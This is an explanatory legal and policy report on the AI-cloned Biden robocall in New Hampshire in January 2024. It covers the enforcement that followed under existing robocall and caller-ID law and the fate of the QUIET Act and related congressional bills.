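# Bills in the US Congress on AI voice robocalls and election deepfakes after the fake Biden call of January 2024

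## What was the fake Biden call, and what did federal law already say about it?

The fake Biden call was a robocall that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to urge Democrats not to vote in New Hampshire's presidential primary. It went out to thousands of voters in the state on 21 January 2024, two days before the primary. A robocall is a call made with an artificial or prerecorded voice, or with an autodialer, which stores or produces telephone numbers using a random or sequential number generator and dials them. In the following months, members of Congress introduced bills on AI in robocalls, chiefly the QUIET Act, and pushed for bills on election deepfakes that were already pending. A deepfake is audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. How much those bills would have added depends on what the law already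 covered. The New Hampshire case is a good test of that, because federal regulators, state prosecutors and private plaintiffs all used existing laws to pursue the same man.

### The call

The fake Biden voice reminded listeners of Tuesday's primary, said Republicans were trying to get Democrats to vote in theirs ("What a bunch of malarkey"), and added, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." This falsely implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November.

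Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the calls. The fullest account is in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that enforces the robocall laws. The order draws on emails, subpoena answers and a recorded interview with Kramer. Kramer wrote the script and sent it to an acquaintance on the Saturday morning. Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* identified the acquaintance as Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician. Carpenter made the audio with ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions before lunch. Kramer's father paid the $150 fee.

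Kramer also wanted a caller ID that people in New Hampshire would trust. Biden was not on the ballot, and a political committee was running a write-in campaign for him. Kramer found the mobile number of the committee's treasurer in its filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and used it as the caller ID. Regulators call falsifying caller ID in this way spoofing. The FCC withheld the treasurer's name, but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) in a later lawsuit identified her as Kathy Sullivan, a former leader of the state Democratic Party who had no part in the scheme. With Kramer's permission, the calling company added a closing line telling people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls, and she had received eleven calls by about eight that evening.

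Nobody knows exactly how many people the message reached. The FCC counted 9,581 calls, using information from Life Corporation, the Texas company whose equipment placed them. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit put the figure at 13,235, apparently from numbers that the carrier Lingo Telecom gave the FCC and that the FCC did not verify. New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 people, according to HuffPost, while New Hampshire Public Radio, in *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden back to Texas* (2024), gave roughly 20,000. The FCC's count is the best supported, but it includes all calls placed, some of which presumably went unanswered.

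### The law in January 2024

The main federal law on robocalls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). It requires callers to get a person's prior express consent before playing an artificial or prerecorded voice. For mobile phones, the rule covers practically all calls except emergency calls, and it also applies to autodialed calls. Home landlines get weaker protection because the FCC has exempted some kinds of calls to them, as Congress allowed. According to the FCC's consumer guide, political campaigns may send prerecorded messages to landlines without consent.

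The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) goes further and describes the TCPA as placing no restriction on non-advertising recorded calls to landlines. This slightly overstates the exemption, because even an exempt message must state at the start who is responsible for it and then offer an automated way to opt out, by voice or by pressing a key, with a toll-free number if the message is left on an answering machine. People who receive an illegal call can sue for $500 per violation, or up to three times that if the violation was willful or knowing. State attorneys general can also sue.

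The consent rule therefore made the Biden call illegal on mobile phones, but calls to landlines were arguably exempt as political calls.

The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids knowingly transmitting misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. It applies regardless of the call's content or the kind of phone that receives it. A doctor who calls from home and displays the surgery's number does not break the law, because the doctor has no such intent. At the time of the Biden call, the FCC could impose a forfeiture (a civil fine) of up to $14,067 for each violation without first issuing a warning.

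The TRACED Act of 2019 raised the fines for TCPA violations, gave the FCC longer to pursue intentional ones, and led to rules requiring phone companies to authenticate caller ID. Under the authentication system, STIR/SHAKEN, the company that first puts a call on the network signs it with one of three grades. The top grade means that the company knows its customer and knows that the customer is allowed to use the number. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the system checks only routing data, so it cannot detect an AI voice. The Act also required the FCC to designate an industry group to trace illegal calls to their source. Tracing worked well in this case, and by 6 February, sixteen days after the calls, the FCC had sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter.

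Election law was less useful against the call. The Federal Election Campaign Act (FECA), which the FEC enforces, bans "fraudulent misrepresentation", but this ban covers only candidates and their employees and agents, who may not pose as speaking for a rival candidate or party on a matter damaging to that rival. A separate clause forbids anyone to pose as a candidate's representative to raise money, but Kramer asked for none. He did have a contract with the campaign of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, to get Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. Kramer insisted that the campaign knew nothing about the calls. If that is true, he was not acting as its agent and the first ban did not apply to him.

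### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

On 8 February 2024 the FCC released a unanimous declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). It confirmed that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA, which does not define the word. The FCC reasoned that such a voice is artificial, even when it copies a real person's, because nobody is speaking the words.

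The FCC was considering the question before the New Hampshire call. When it opened its inquiry into AI calls in November 2023, it suggested that the existing ban covered voice cloning. Twenty-six state attorneys general urged this reading on 16 January, five days before the call, and no commenter opposed it. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks did mention the New Hampshire call in his statement on the ruling.

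The ruling hardly mattered for the Biden call itself, because Kramer's message was a recording and the TCPA already covered "artificial or prerecorded" voices. The same rule would have applied if a human impressionist had recorded the script. The ruling matters more for systems that talk back to the listener, because their operators might otherwise have argued that their software was equivalent to a live agent.

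The FCC's ruling also left the TCPA's exemptions unchanged. The law treats an AI voice on a political call to a landline like any other recorded voice, and callers need not disclose that the voice is AI. The FCC had proposed a disclosure rule by September 2024, but Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the agency showed signs of shifting toward looser regulation after Donald Trump won the presidency. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts hearing private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA, so the ruling does not bind those courts.

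### What enforcement achieved without a new law

The FCC had used the TCPA against voter suppression before. In 2023 it fined John Burkman and Jacob Wohl $5,134,000 under that law over robocalls in the 2020 election. Against Kramer it relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act alone. It proposed the fine in May 2024, Kramer sent no substantive reply, and in September the FCC imposed it in full. The calculation started from $1,000 a call, the usual base in mass-spoofing cases. The FCC doubled this because the conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful, and then applied it only to the 3,000 calls that its staff had checked one by one:

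$1,000 × 2 × 3,000 = $6,000,000

The FCC fined Kramer for displaying someone else's phone number, and cited the misuse of AI as a reason for a heavier penalty. If he had displayed his own number, this fine would have had no legal basis, no matter how well the call imitated Biden.

Kramer had thirty days to pay the $6 million fine. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that he was still refusing. The fine is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests, because the FCC cannot sue him to collect it and has to refer unpaid fines to the Department of Justice, which often has other priorities. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department actively pursued collection in two of the nine robocall cases that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023.

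Lingo was easier to hold to account because a phone company needs the FCC's goodwill to stay in business. Its offence also concerned caller ID. It had given the spoofed calls the top STIR/SHAKEN grade without establishing that Life Corporation's customer had any right to Sullivan's number. The FCC first proposed a $2 million fine, then settled for $1 million in August 2024. Lingo agreed to adopt a plan for stricter checks on its customers and to pay in four installments, according to JD Supra's *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*.

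New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer over the content of the message, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted to the calls on the stand and said he had meant them as a warning about AI. Ramer reported that Kramer's lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, and that he had impersonated no candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. These arguments rest on state law and a very unusual primary, so they are of little help in predicting how a jury would treat the same call in an ordinary election.

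The League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters filed a civil lawsuit against Kramer and the companies under the TCPA, the Voting Rights Act (which forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing voters) and two state laws on political calls. Because all three voters had received the call on landlines, Life Corporation and its affiliate Voice Broadcasting, the firm Kramer had hired, argued that it was an exempt political call that needed no consent. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire declined to decide whether the call was exempt. The judge reasoned that even an exempt call needs a proper way to opt out, and that sending people to an uninvolved woman's private number was plainly not one.

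Kramer never appeared, so the court entered a default judgment against him on 21 November 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge had found him liable under all four laws and explained that his acquittal didn't prevent this because civil claims need a lower standard of proof. Each voter won $7,500, which is triple the sum of $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under state law. Kramer has said he will not pay this money either. The court also barred him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. The judgment is a weak precedent, although the League of Women Voters called it a critical one. In a default, the court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and the magistrate judge assumed without deciding that private parties may sue under that section of the Voting Rights Act.

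### Which bills came before the call

Several of the bills that people associate with the New Hampshire call are older than it is.

| Date | Bill | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | S. 1596 | AI in political advertisements |
| September 2023 | S. 2770 | Deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates |
| **21 January 2024** | **The fake Biden call** | |
| 29 January 2024 | QUIET Act | AI in robocalls |
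| March 2024 | S. 3875 | AI in political advertisements |
| Early 2025 | H.R. 334 | AI in recorded calls |
| 5 February 2025 | QUIET Act, reintroduced as H.R. 1027 | AI in robocalls |

The call cannot have prompted the first two bills, though it gave their sponsors an example. In his statement on the FCC's ruling, Starks mentioned that senators had already introduced a bipartisan bill against AI content that falsely depicts candidates. S. 3875 came after the call, but its lead sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, had already sponsored S. 1596 on much the same subject, so the call could explain at most the timing of her new bill.

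Representative Eric Sorensen, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the QUIET Act eight days after the call. The bill deals with the technology Kramer used, but the reasons Sorensen has given for it are about fraud. In his office's *Sorensen Reintroduces Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on AI Robocalls* (2025), he spoke of older people and working families facing callers who use "new technologies to impersonate their loved ones, their bank, or the government". His Republican co-sponsor, Juan Ciscomani, talked about scammers taking Arizonans' money, and neither man mentioned Biden, New Hampshire or elections.

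That release came out a year after the bill was first introduced, so it is weak evidence of what Sorensen had in mind in January 2024. Still, scams with cloned voices were a known problem well before Kramer wrote his script. The FCC's ruling cites 2023 news reports about them, and Starks described parents who had heard what they thought was their kidnapped child on the phone. The call may well have sped up the QUIET Act, but its sponsors describe a different problem.

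## What would the QUIET Act change?

The QUIET Act would make callers disclose any use of AI at the start of a robocall or text message. It would also double the maximum penalties when someone breaks the robocall laws while using AI to impersonate a person or organisation. The bill would add both provisions to section 227 of the Communications Act, which contains the TCPA and, in subsection (e), the ban on malicious spoofing. It would not ban AI voices or change the rules on consent.

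The current House version, H.R. 1027, the *Quashing Unwanted and Interruptive Electronic Telecommunications Act* (2025), has the same wording as H.R. 7123, which Sorensen introduced in January 2024. S. 3354, which John Curtis and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate, differs only in the phrasing of one cross-reference. The sponsors therefore made no substantive changes after the FCC ruled that AI voices are "artificial", or after any of the cases against Kramer.

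### The duty to disclose

Under Section 2, if "a person making a robocall uses artificial intelligence to emulate a human being", that person must disclose the use of AI at the beginning of the call or text. The bill does not define artificial intelligence or explain what it means to emulate a human being, and it prescribes no wording for the disclosure. A cloned voice clearly counts. It is less clear whether the rule covers a flat synthetic voice reading a pharmacy reminder, or a text that an employee drafted with a chatbot. Virginia Bell Flynn, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, asked whether prerecorded messages would count as AI. A plain recording of a human speaker presumably would not, because the duty applies only to robocalls that use AI.

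The duty has no exceptions, so it would apply even to emergency calls and to calls to people who had agreed to be called, both of which the TCPA's consent rule allows. It would also apply to political calls to landlines, where a campaign can currently play an AI voice without disclosing that it is AI. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* (section 227) lets the FCC exempt non-commercial calls to landlines only from the consent rule for those lines, so the agency could not use that power to waive the new notice. A company whose AI system answers calls from customers would not have to notify them, since the company is not making the call.

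Under the bill, a call or text is a robocall if it uses an artificial or prerecorded voice or "an artificially generated message". It is also a robocall if it comes from equipment that contacts "stored telephone numbers" or numbers from a random or sequential number generator, unless that equipment needs "substantial human intervention" to make the call or send the text.

The reference to stored numbers is much wider than the TCPA's definition of an autodialer, as the Supreme Court read it in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). The Court held that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers, so Facebook's system, which stored numbers and automatically texted them login alerts, did not qualify. A system that works through a list of chosen numbers therefore usually falls outside the definition. Its calls still need consent if they use an artificial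 or recorded voice, but a text has no voice, so the consent rule largely doesn't cover texts sent to a list of numbers.

The QUIET Act would adopt roughly the reading that the Court rejected, but only for the disclosure duty; the consent rule would keep its narrow definition. The exemption for human intervention makes sense because an ordinary smartphone also stores and dials numbers. But it would leave courts to decide how much human effort is "substantial", and the Supreme Court declined to draw that kind of line in *Duguid*.

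The wording on stored numbers probably matters less than it seems to. When AI emulates a human being on the phone, the call nearly always has an artificial voice, which makes it a robocall however the caller dialled. The exemption for human intervention doesn't apply then either, so someone who typed in a single number and played a cloned voice would have to disclose it. The wording could matter when a live caller uses software to change his voice as he speaks, because whether such a voice is artificial is debatable.

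The bill goes furthest beyond current law on text messages. The phrase "artificially generated message" appears to cover an AI-written text, even one sent to a single person. The bill's definition of a text message also includes short codes (the five- or six-digit numbers that businesses text from) and RCS, a newer messaging format than SMS. The definition in the existing spoofing ban mentions neither.

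### The penalties

Section 3 would double the maximum fine when someone violates section 227 and, in the same call or text, uses AI to pose as a person or organisation in order to defraud, do harm or wrongfully gain something of value. This is the same intent test as in the spoofing ban. The section creates no new offence. A business that forgets the disclosure on an honest AI call would face only the ordinary maximum, so Flynn misread the bill in writing that fines would double if callers failed to give the disclosure.

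| Provision | Violation | Current maximum | Under the QUIET Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227(b)(4)(A) | Robocall without consent | $25,132 | $50,264 |
| 227(b)(4)(B) | The same, with intent to violate | $37,398 | $74,796 |
| 227(e)(5)(A) | Malicious spoofing | $14,432 | $28,864 |
| 503(b) | Other violations, including a missing AI notice | $25,132 | $50,264 |
| 227(e)(5)(B) | Malicious spoofing, criminal fine | $10,000 | $20,000 |
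| 501 | Other willful and knowing violations, criminal fine | $10,000 | $20,000 |

These amounts are for a single violation by someone who is not a phone company or broadcaster. A phone company's maximum penalty under section 503(b) is $251,322, which the bill would double to $502,644. The $37,398 for intentional consent violations is the ordinary $25,132 plus an additional penalty of up to $12,266.

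The civil maximums come from the FCC's *Annual Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties To Reflect Inflation* (2025). They normally rise every January, but the government shutdown in autumn 2025 left officials without the October price data they needed. The FCC therefore kept the 2025 figures, as stated in *Enforcement Bureau Affirms Cancellation of Adjustments of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (2026). The yearly adjustment does not apply to criminal fines.

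The bill would not change prison terms or the damages that private plaintiffs can win. The U.S. Code's *Penal Provisions; Forfeitures* (2023) sets a maximum of one year in prison for a willful and knowing violation, or two years for a repeat offender. A scammer who steals money by phone already faces a much harsher penalty, since the FCC lists wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, among the crimes that malicious spoofing can involve. Compared with that penalty, an extra $10,000 on the criminal fine is unlikely to deter anyone.

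### What would it have done about the New Hampshire call?

The QUIET Act's higher maximum penalties would apply only to violations after the bill became law, so they would not apply to Kramer for the January 2024 call.

There was clearly an underlying violation, because the FCC fined Kramer for spoofing, and the spoofing ban is part of section 227. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) pointed out that the FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of violating the TCPA, but that would not have mattered. Kramer did not place the calls himself, but the FCC can treat someone as making a call if he is closely enough involved in placing it. Kramer supplied the recording, the list of voters, the schedule and the false caller ID.

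The QUIET Act would have added a second violation, because the message did not open with a notice that the voice was AI. Kramer sent the calling company a list of Democratic primary voters from 2020, so under *Duguid* the equipment was probably not an autodialer. Under the Act, the AI voice alone would have made the call a robocall.

The intent test would have been easy to meet, at least before the FCC. The FCC found that Kramer intended to defraud voters, and it counted the imitation of Biden's voice among his false representations. It also found that he meant to harm both the voters and Kathy Sullivan, whose phone number he used. In the FCC's view, intent to defraud requires a knowingly false statement about something material, made with intent to deceive, whether or not anyone is fooled.

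Kramer did not contest any of this, so the finding is untested. If the Justice Department sued him for the money, the court would have to hold a new trial, where Kramer could argue, as he did to the New Hampshire jury, that he was trying to warn people about AI.

The old ceiling did not limit the fine at all. In 2024 the maximum for spoofing was $14,067 a call, and the FCC charged Kramer $2,000 a call for the 3,000 calls it had checked:

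- Fine imposed: 3,000 × $2,000 = $6,000,000
- Maximum at the time: 3,000 × $14,067 = $42,201,000
- Maximum under the QUIET Act: 3,000 × $28,134 = $84,402,000

The FCC's penalty was about a seventh of the legal maximum, and the agency could have raised the total by checking more of the 9,581 calls. A higher maximum might have encouraged it to ask for more, but nothing in its calculation suggests that the existing limit kept it from doing so.

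The disclosure duty would matter more if Kramer had displayed his own number, called only landlines and offered a proper way to opt out. The spoofing ban would not have applied, and the call would arguably have been exempt from the consent rule, but it would still have been illegal under the QUIET Act without an AI notice.

The FCC would have struggled to punish it, though. Under section 503(b), the agency must normally send a formal warning to anyone without an FCC licence, and can fine that person only if they repeat the same kind of conduct. Congress removed this step for consent violations and for spoofing, but the QUIET Act does not remove it for the new disclosure duty. A consultant who ran a single deceptive campaign two days before a primary could therefore expect a warning instead of a fine, and would probably receive it after the vote.

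Federal prosecutors could still bring a criminal case for a first offence. New Hampshire could also sue, because section 227 lets states act against a pattern of calls that violates any part of it. At $500 a call, the claim for 9,581 calls would total $4,790,500. The state could already have sued over the calls that reached mobile phones without consent, so the Act would mainly have added claims over calls to landlines.

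### Would it stop scammers?

The main public critic of the bill is Kevin Rupy, a telecommunications lawyer at Wiley Rein who helped develop the industry group that traces illegal robocalls. Speaking for himself, Rupy (2026) told a House subcommittee in July, in *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, that the TCPA mostly burdens lawful callers because scammers ignore it. He argued that the QUIET Act would further complicate an already complicated law without slowing illegal callers. He wanted Congress to go after criminal organisations directly and to strengthen enforcement and tracing.

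Kramer's behaviour supports Rupy's point about who would obey. The morning after the calls, he sent a news article about them to Paul Carpenter, who had made the audio, with the message "shhhhhhh". He later told Carpenter that nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed, and Carpenter said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer came forward only after Carpenter had gone public. A caller who thinks he cannot be traced, and whose message works only if people believe it is Biden, will not start by saying that the voice is AI.

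Rupy's argument is weaker on the burden to honest callers. Flynn expected that businesses would have to rewrite their scripts, and perhaps train staff and adjust automated systems. But the TCPA already requires artificial and recorded messages to identify the caller at the beginning, so one more sentence is a small addition. The vague definitions are likely to cause more trouble, because a cautious company may not know which of its messages need the notice. His claim that the bill would only burden legitimate communications is wrong about section 3, which affects only callers who have broken the law and meant to do harm.

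Rupy's broader complaint about the TCPA is that plaintiffs' lawyers abuse the right to sue under it, which makes mistakes expensive for companies that are trying to comply. The new disclosure duty appears to carry no such right. Section 227 allows private lawsuits over violations of subsection (b), on consent, and of the do-not-call rules under subsection (c). The bill would put the disclosure duty in a new subsection (k), without adding a right to sue over it. A court could infer one, but that would be surprising, because Congress expressly provided the right for other parts of the same section. This answers much of Rupy's objection, but it also weakens the bill. The three New Hampshire voters who won $7,500 each could not have sued over the missing AI notice, and would still have had to rely on the laws they used.

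Rep. Eric Sorensen said the bill would hold scammers accountable (Office of Rep. Eric Sorensen, *Sorensen’s Bipartisan Bill to Fight Robocall Scams Clears Key Step*, 2026). Another supporter, Bill Sweeney of AARP, the lobby group for older Americans, said people should not have to wonder whether a voice belongs to a relative in distress, a government official or an AI impersonator.

A disclosure rule would help people recognise lawful AI calls, which has some value as those calls become more common. It can't answer the question Sweeney raised, because impersonators are the callers least likely to comply. It could also backfire slightly if people came to assume that any voice without a notice was human.

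The case for deterrence depends on whether the government can catch scammers and collect penalties from them, and many may be abroad. The Congressional Research Service cites the Federal Trade Commission's view that a large share of illegal robocalls, perhaps most, come from overseas. Rupy cites tracing data in which fewer than 10 percent of traces involved calls from abroad, though he adds that some companies claiming to be American appear to be based elsewhere.

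In Rupy's best example of successful enforcement, the FCC ordered all US phone companies to act against a car-warranty scam that had placed more than 5 billion calls in three months in 2021. The calls fell by 80 percent within 24 hours, and this success did not depend on fines.

### Targeted calls and unpaid fines

The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2026 that a scam call in a relative's cloned voice "would not legally be considered a robocall" unless the caller also used an autodialer, and that such targeted calls probably don't involve one. If that were correct, the robocall laws would not cover the calls that worry AARP most.

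The TCPA's consent rule appears to cover AI-voice calls even when the caller does not use an autodialer. The rule applies to calls that use an autodialer *or* an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the FCC has ruled that AI voices are artificial. The QUIET Act's definition also covers calls with an artificial voice, however the caller dials. It is less clear whether a voice counts as artificial when a scammer speaks live through software that makes him sound like someone else. The FCC reasoned that an AI voice is artificial because nobody is speaking the words, but here the scammer is speaking them.

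A single call to one grandmother is still much less likely to start an investigation than thousands of calls to voters. The industry's tracing group picks its cases from evidence of harmful calling campaigns, such as complaints and suspicious calling patterns.

The Congressional Research Service also points out that people who make illegal robocalls rarely pay their fines, which is a stronger argument against section 3. The Justice Department, which has to collect the fines, had pursued only two of nine cases referred to it, and neither it nor the FCC collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023.

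The results in 2024 were only slightly better. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department recovered a $9.9 million penalty from a man in Idaho over thousands of spoofed calls, though the department said in its headline only that a court had entered the penalty. A company that had helped place billions of illegal robocalls agreed to a $10 million penalty but did not have to pay it because it had no money.

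The QUIET Act would not make penalties easier to collect. Kramer has refused to pay $6 million, and there is little reason to think he would have paid $12 million. Lingo agreed to pay, but section 3 would not have raised its maximum penalty, because the FCC had accused it of breaking the caller ID authentication rules, which are separate from section 227, and Kramer was the one who had used AI to impersonate Biden.

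## What other robocall bills were introduced, and what became of them all?

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the bills on AI in robocalls, and no committee had voted on one. The QUIET Act got the furthest, receiving a subcommittee hearing in July 2026. Two months later a House committee approved a different robocall bill, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, which puts pressure on phone companies and has no provisions on AI.

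| Bill | Number | Lead sponsors | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Disturb Act | H.R. 7116 | Pallone | Referral to subcommittee, 2 February 2024 |
| R U REAL Act | H.R. 7120 | Schakowsky | Referral to subcommittee, 2 February 2024 |
| QUIET Act (118th Congress) | H.R. 7123 | Sorensen, Ciscomani | Referral to subcommittee, 2 February 2024 |
| CLEAR Voices Act | H.R. 334 | Allen | Referral to committee, 13 January 2025 |
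| QUIET Act (House, 119th) | H.R. 1027 | Sorensen, Ciscomani | Subcommittee hearing, 22 July 2026 |
| QUIET Act (Senate, 119th) | S. 3354 | Curtis, Blumenthal | Referral to committee, 4 December 2025 |
| Foreign Robocall Elimination Act (House) | H.R. 6152 | McDowell, Morrison | Approval by full committee, 16 September 2026 |
| Foreign Robocall Elimination Act (Senate) | S. 2666 | Budd, Welch | Committee report to the Senate, 1 June 2026 |

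### Pallone's package

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the Do Not Disturb Act on 29 January 2024, the same day Sorensen introduced the QUIET Act. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Lawmakers Introduce Slew of AI Bills* (2024), described Pallone's bill as a package that included the QUIET Act and a third bill, the R U REAL Act. Pallone's bill contains the QUIET Act's AI notice and doubled penalties in practically the same words, and Sorensen co-sponsored it.

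AI was a small part of the package, which was mainly meant to undo the Supreme Court's narrow reading of "autodialer" in *Facebook v. Duguid*. According to AGORA's copy of the *Do Not Disturb Act*, Pallone would have extended the QUIET Act's broad definition of a robocall to the consent rule. A business or campaign that sent automated texts to a stored list of mobile numbers would then generally have needed each person's consent. Because recipients can sue over violations of that rule, the change could have cost legitimate senders far more than adding one sentence to the start of a call.

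Only the AI provisions of Pallone's bill could have been "a direct response" to incidents including the fake Biden call, though *House Democrats propose crackdown on fake, AI-generated robocalls* (Fung, CNN) described the whole bill that way. The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, had asked Congress for a new definition in November 2023, two months before the call, because the old one left her agency "stuck in the nineties", according to *Pallone Introduces Bill to Expand FCC Robocall Authorities* (Neenan, 2024). Pallone's own statement complained about loopholes that the Supreme Court had opened.

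Pallone's spokesperson told CNN that the new restrictions would apply equally to political and non-political robocalls. This was true of the requirement to disclose AI, but the bill kept the FCC's power to exempt non-commercial calls to landlines from the consent rule. A campaign could still have used a cloned voice in calls to landlines without consent, as long as it disclosed the AI.

The package would also have required companies that carry calls over the internet to verify every customer's identity, monitor their traffic for robocalls and investigate suspicious customers. If a company broke these rules, its directors, officers and anyone who owned at least half of it would also have been liable. This is a serious answer to the problem of unpaid fines, because a small phone company can shut down with no money left, while its owner may still have some.

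These duties might not have stopped the New Hampshire call, even if they had applied to Lingo. Lingo's customer, Life Corporation, was an established company, and the false caller ID came from Life's own customer.

The bill would also have required phone companies to offer free robocall blocking and the FCC to publish a monthly report on the 100 largest campaigns of illegal or suspected illegal robocalls. It would have narrowed the hours when telemarketers may call homes from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB7116*, lists ten sponsors, all Democrats. The bill did not advance past the subcommittee.

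Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a separate bill, the *R U REAL Act*, on the same day. It would have given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 180 days to require an AI notice at the start of sales calls and texts (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). It would also have doubled the maximum civil penalty for breaking the FTC's own telemarketing rule if the violation involved malicious AI impersonation, the same condition as in the QUIET Act.

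The FCC's ruling on AI voices requires no such notice and covers only voices, so the R U REAL Act would have given people who receive AI-written sales texts a notice that the ruling does not. It would not have applied to Kramer, who was not selling anything. ProPublica's *R U REAL Act* page lists no action after the referral in February 2024. Neither of these bills is in the Congressional Research Service's May 2026 list of robocall bills in the 119th Congress, although that list also omits the Senate's QUIET Act.

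### The CLEAR Voices Act

Rick Allen, a Georgia Republican, proposed a much smaller change in July 2024. Nextgov's *Lawmaker looks to update standards for AI-generated robocalls* (2024) linked his bill to concern in Congress over the fake Biden call, though Allen's statement was about fraud and privacy. He reintroduced it on 13 January 2025 as H.R. 334, the Creating Legal and Ethical AI Recordings (CLEAR) Voices Act.

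House bill *H.R. 334* (2025) consists of one insertion into section 227(d)(3), which tells the FCC to set technical standards for systems that play artificial or recorded voice messages over the phone. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a message must identify the caller and give a phone number or address, and the system must release the line within five seconds of notification that the person has hung up. The bill would add that these messages include "those created through generative artificial intelligence (genAI), for example voice cloning". The FCC could extend the standards to later technologies.

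The FCC had already reached nearly the same result by ruling that AI voices are "artificial", which means the standards for artificial voices apply to them. At a hearing the day after he introduced the first version of his bill, Allen thanked the agency for its ruling and argued that the bill was still needed. He had a point, because a later FCC could reverse the ruling, and courts hearing private lawsuits have not had to follow it since June 2025.

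But the Allen bill adds its new words to subsection (d), which is the wrong place to fix this. Private lawsuits over AI voices depend mostly on the consent rule in subsection (b), which the bill would leave unchanged. A defendant might even argue that Congress meant to exclude AI voices from subsection (b) because it named them only in subsection (d). That argument would probably fail, because both subsections use the word "artificial", but a single definition for all of section 227 would have avoided it.

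*Congressman Allen Re-Introduces Bill to Curb AI-Generated Robocalls*, from Rep. Rick Allen's office, says the bill would hold AI systems to "the same regulations and standards" as traditional robocalls. This overstates the bill, which would change only the technical standards. It doesn't raise penalties or require callers to disclose AI. It would have made no difference to the New Hampshire call, because the standards already covered recorded messages.

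Allen was vice chair of the subcommittee responsible for the bill, but in June 2026 PolicyRisk's *HR334* page listed no cosponsors, and wtfvote.us' *119-hr334* page showed no action after the day of introduction.

### The QUIET Act in two Congresses

The first version of the QUIET Act had five Democratic sponsors, including Chris Pappas of New Hampshire, and three Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB7123*. The bill went to the House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology on 2 February 2024, and it was still there when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

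Sorensen and Ciscomani reintroduced the QUIET Act on 5 February 2025 as H.R. 1027. Pallone, whose larger bill had also died, praised it in Sorensen's announcement. The bill had 22 cosponsors by May 2026, according to WeVote Project's *QUIET Act* page.

The Senate had no version until 4 December 2025, when John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 3354. They made the same case as Sorensen. Blumenthal said criminals were using AI to trick consumers out of billions of dollars, and the Deseret News cited a July 2025 AARP survey in which 95 percent of adults aged 50 and over had received a scam or illegal robocall in the previous year. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *QUIET Act* page listed no further action in June 2026.

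On the same day, other members introduced the DO NOT Call Act, which would raise robocall penalties whether or not the caller uses AI. *Reps. David Kustoff, Deborah Ross Reintroduce Bipartisan DO NOT Call Act* (Office of Rep. David Kustoff, 2025) lists Senator Catherine Cortez Masto as the sponsor of the Senate version. According to BillTrack50, that version would double the maximum fine for false caller ID from $10,000 to $20,000. Like the QUIET Act, it would raise a limit that was already far above the fine the FCC imposed in Kramer's case.

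### The hearing and the markups of 2026

The QUIET Act finally got a hearing on 22 July 2026. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Richard Hudson, who chairs the subcommittee, scheduled it with five other bills, according to the committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Hudson Announce Hearing on Protecting Communications Networks* (2026). The others were the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act and four bills on robots, network security and broadband. Kevin Rupy, the telecommunications lawyer, testified against the QUIET Act at this hearing.

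Six days later, a headline from Sorensen's office announced that the bill "Clears Key Step". The step was the hearing, where committees take evidence. They vote at markups, so no committee had yet approved the bill. The headline alone could suggest that the bill had passed a vote, though the body of the release accurately describes it as "recently included" in a hearing. The release also mentions that Sorensen had sent the subcommittee a statement urging it to advance the bill.

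The subcommittee left the QUIET Act out of its markup on 1 September. It took up the other five bills from the July hearing and a bill by Guthrie and Pallone on satellite licensing. All six passed by voice vote, according to Legis1.

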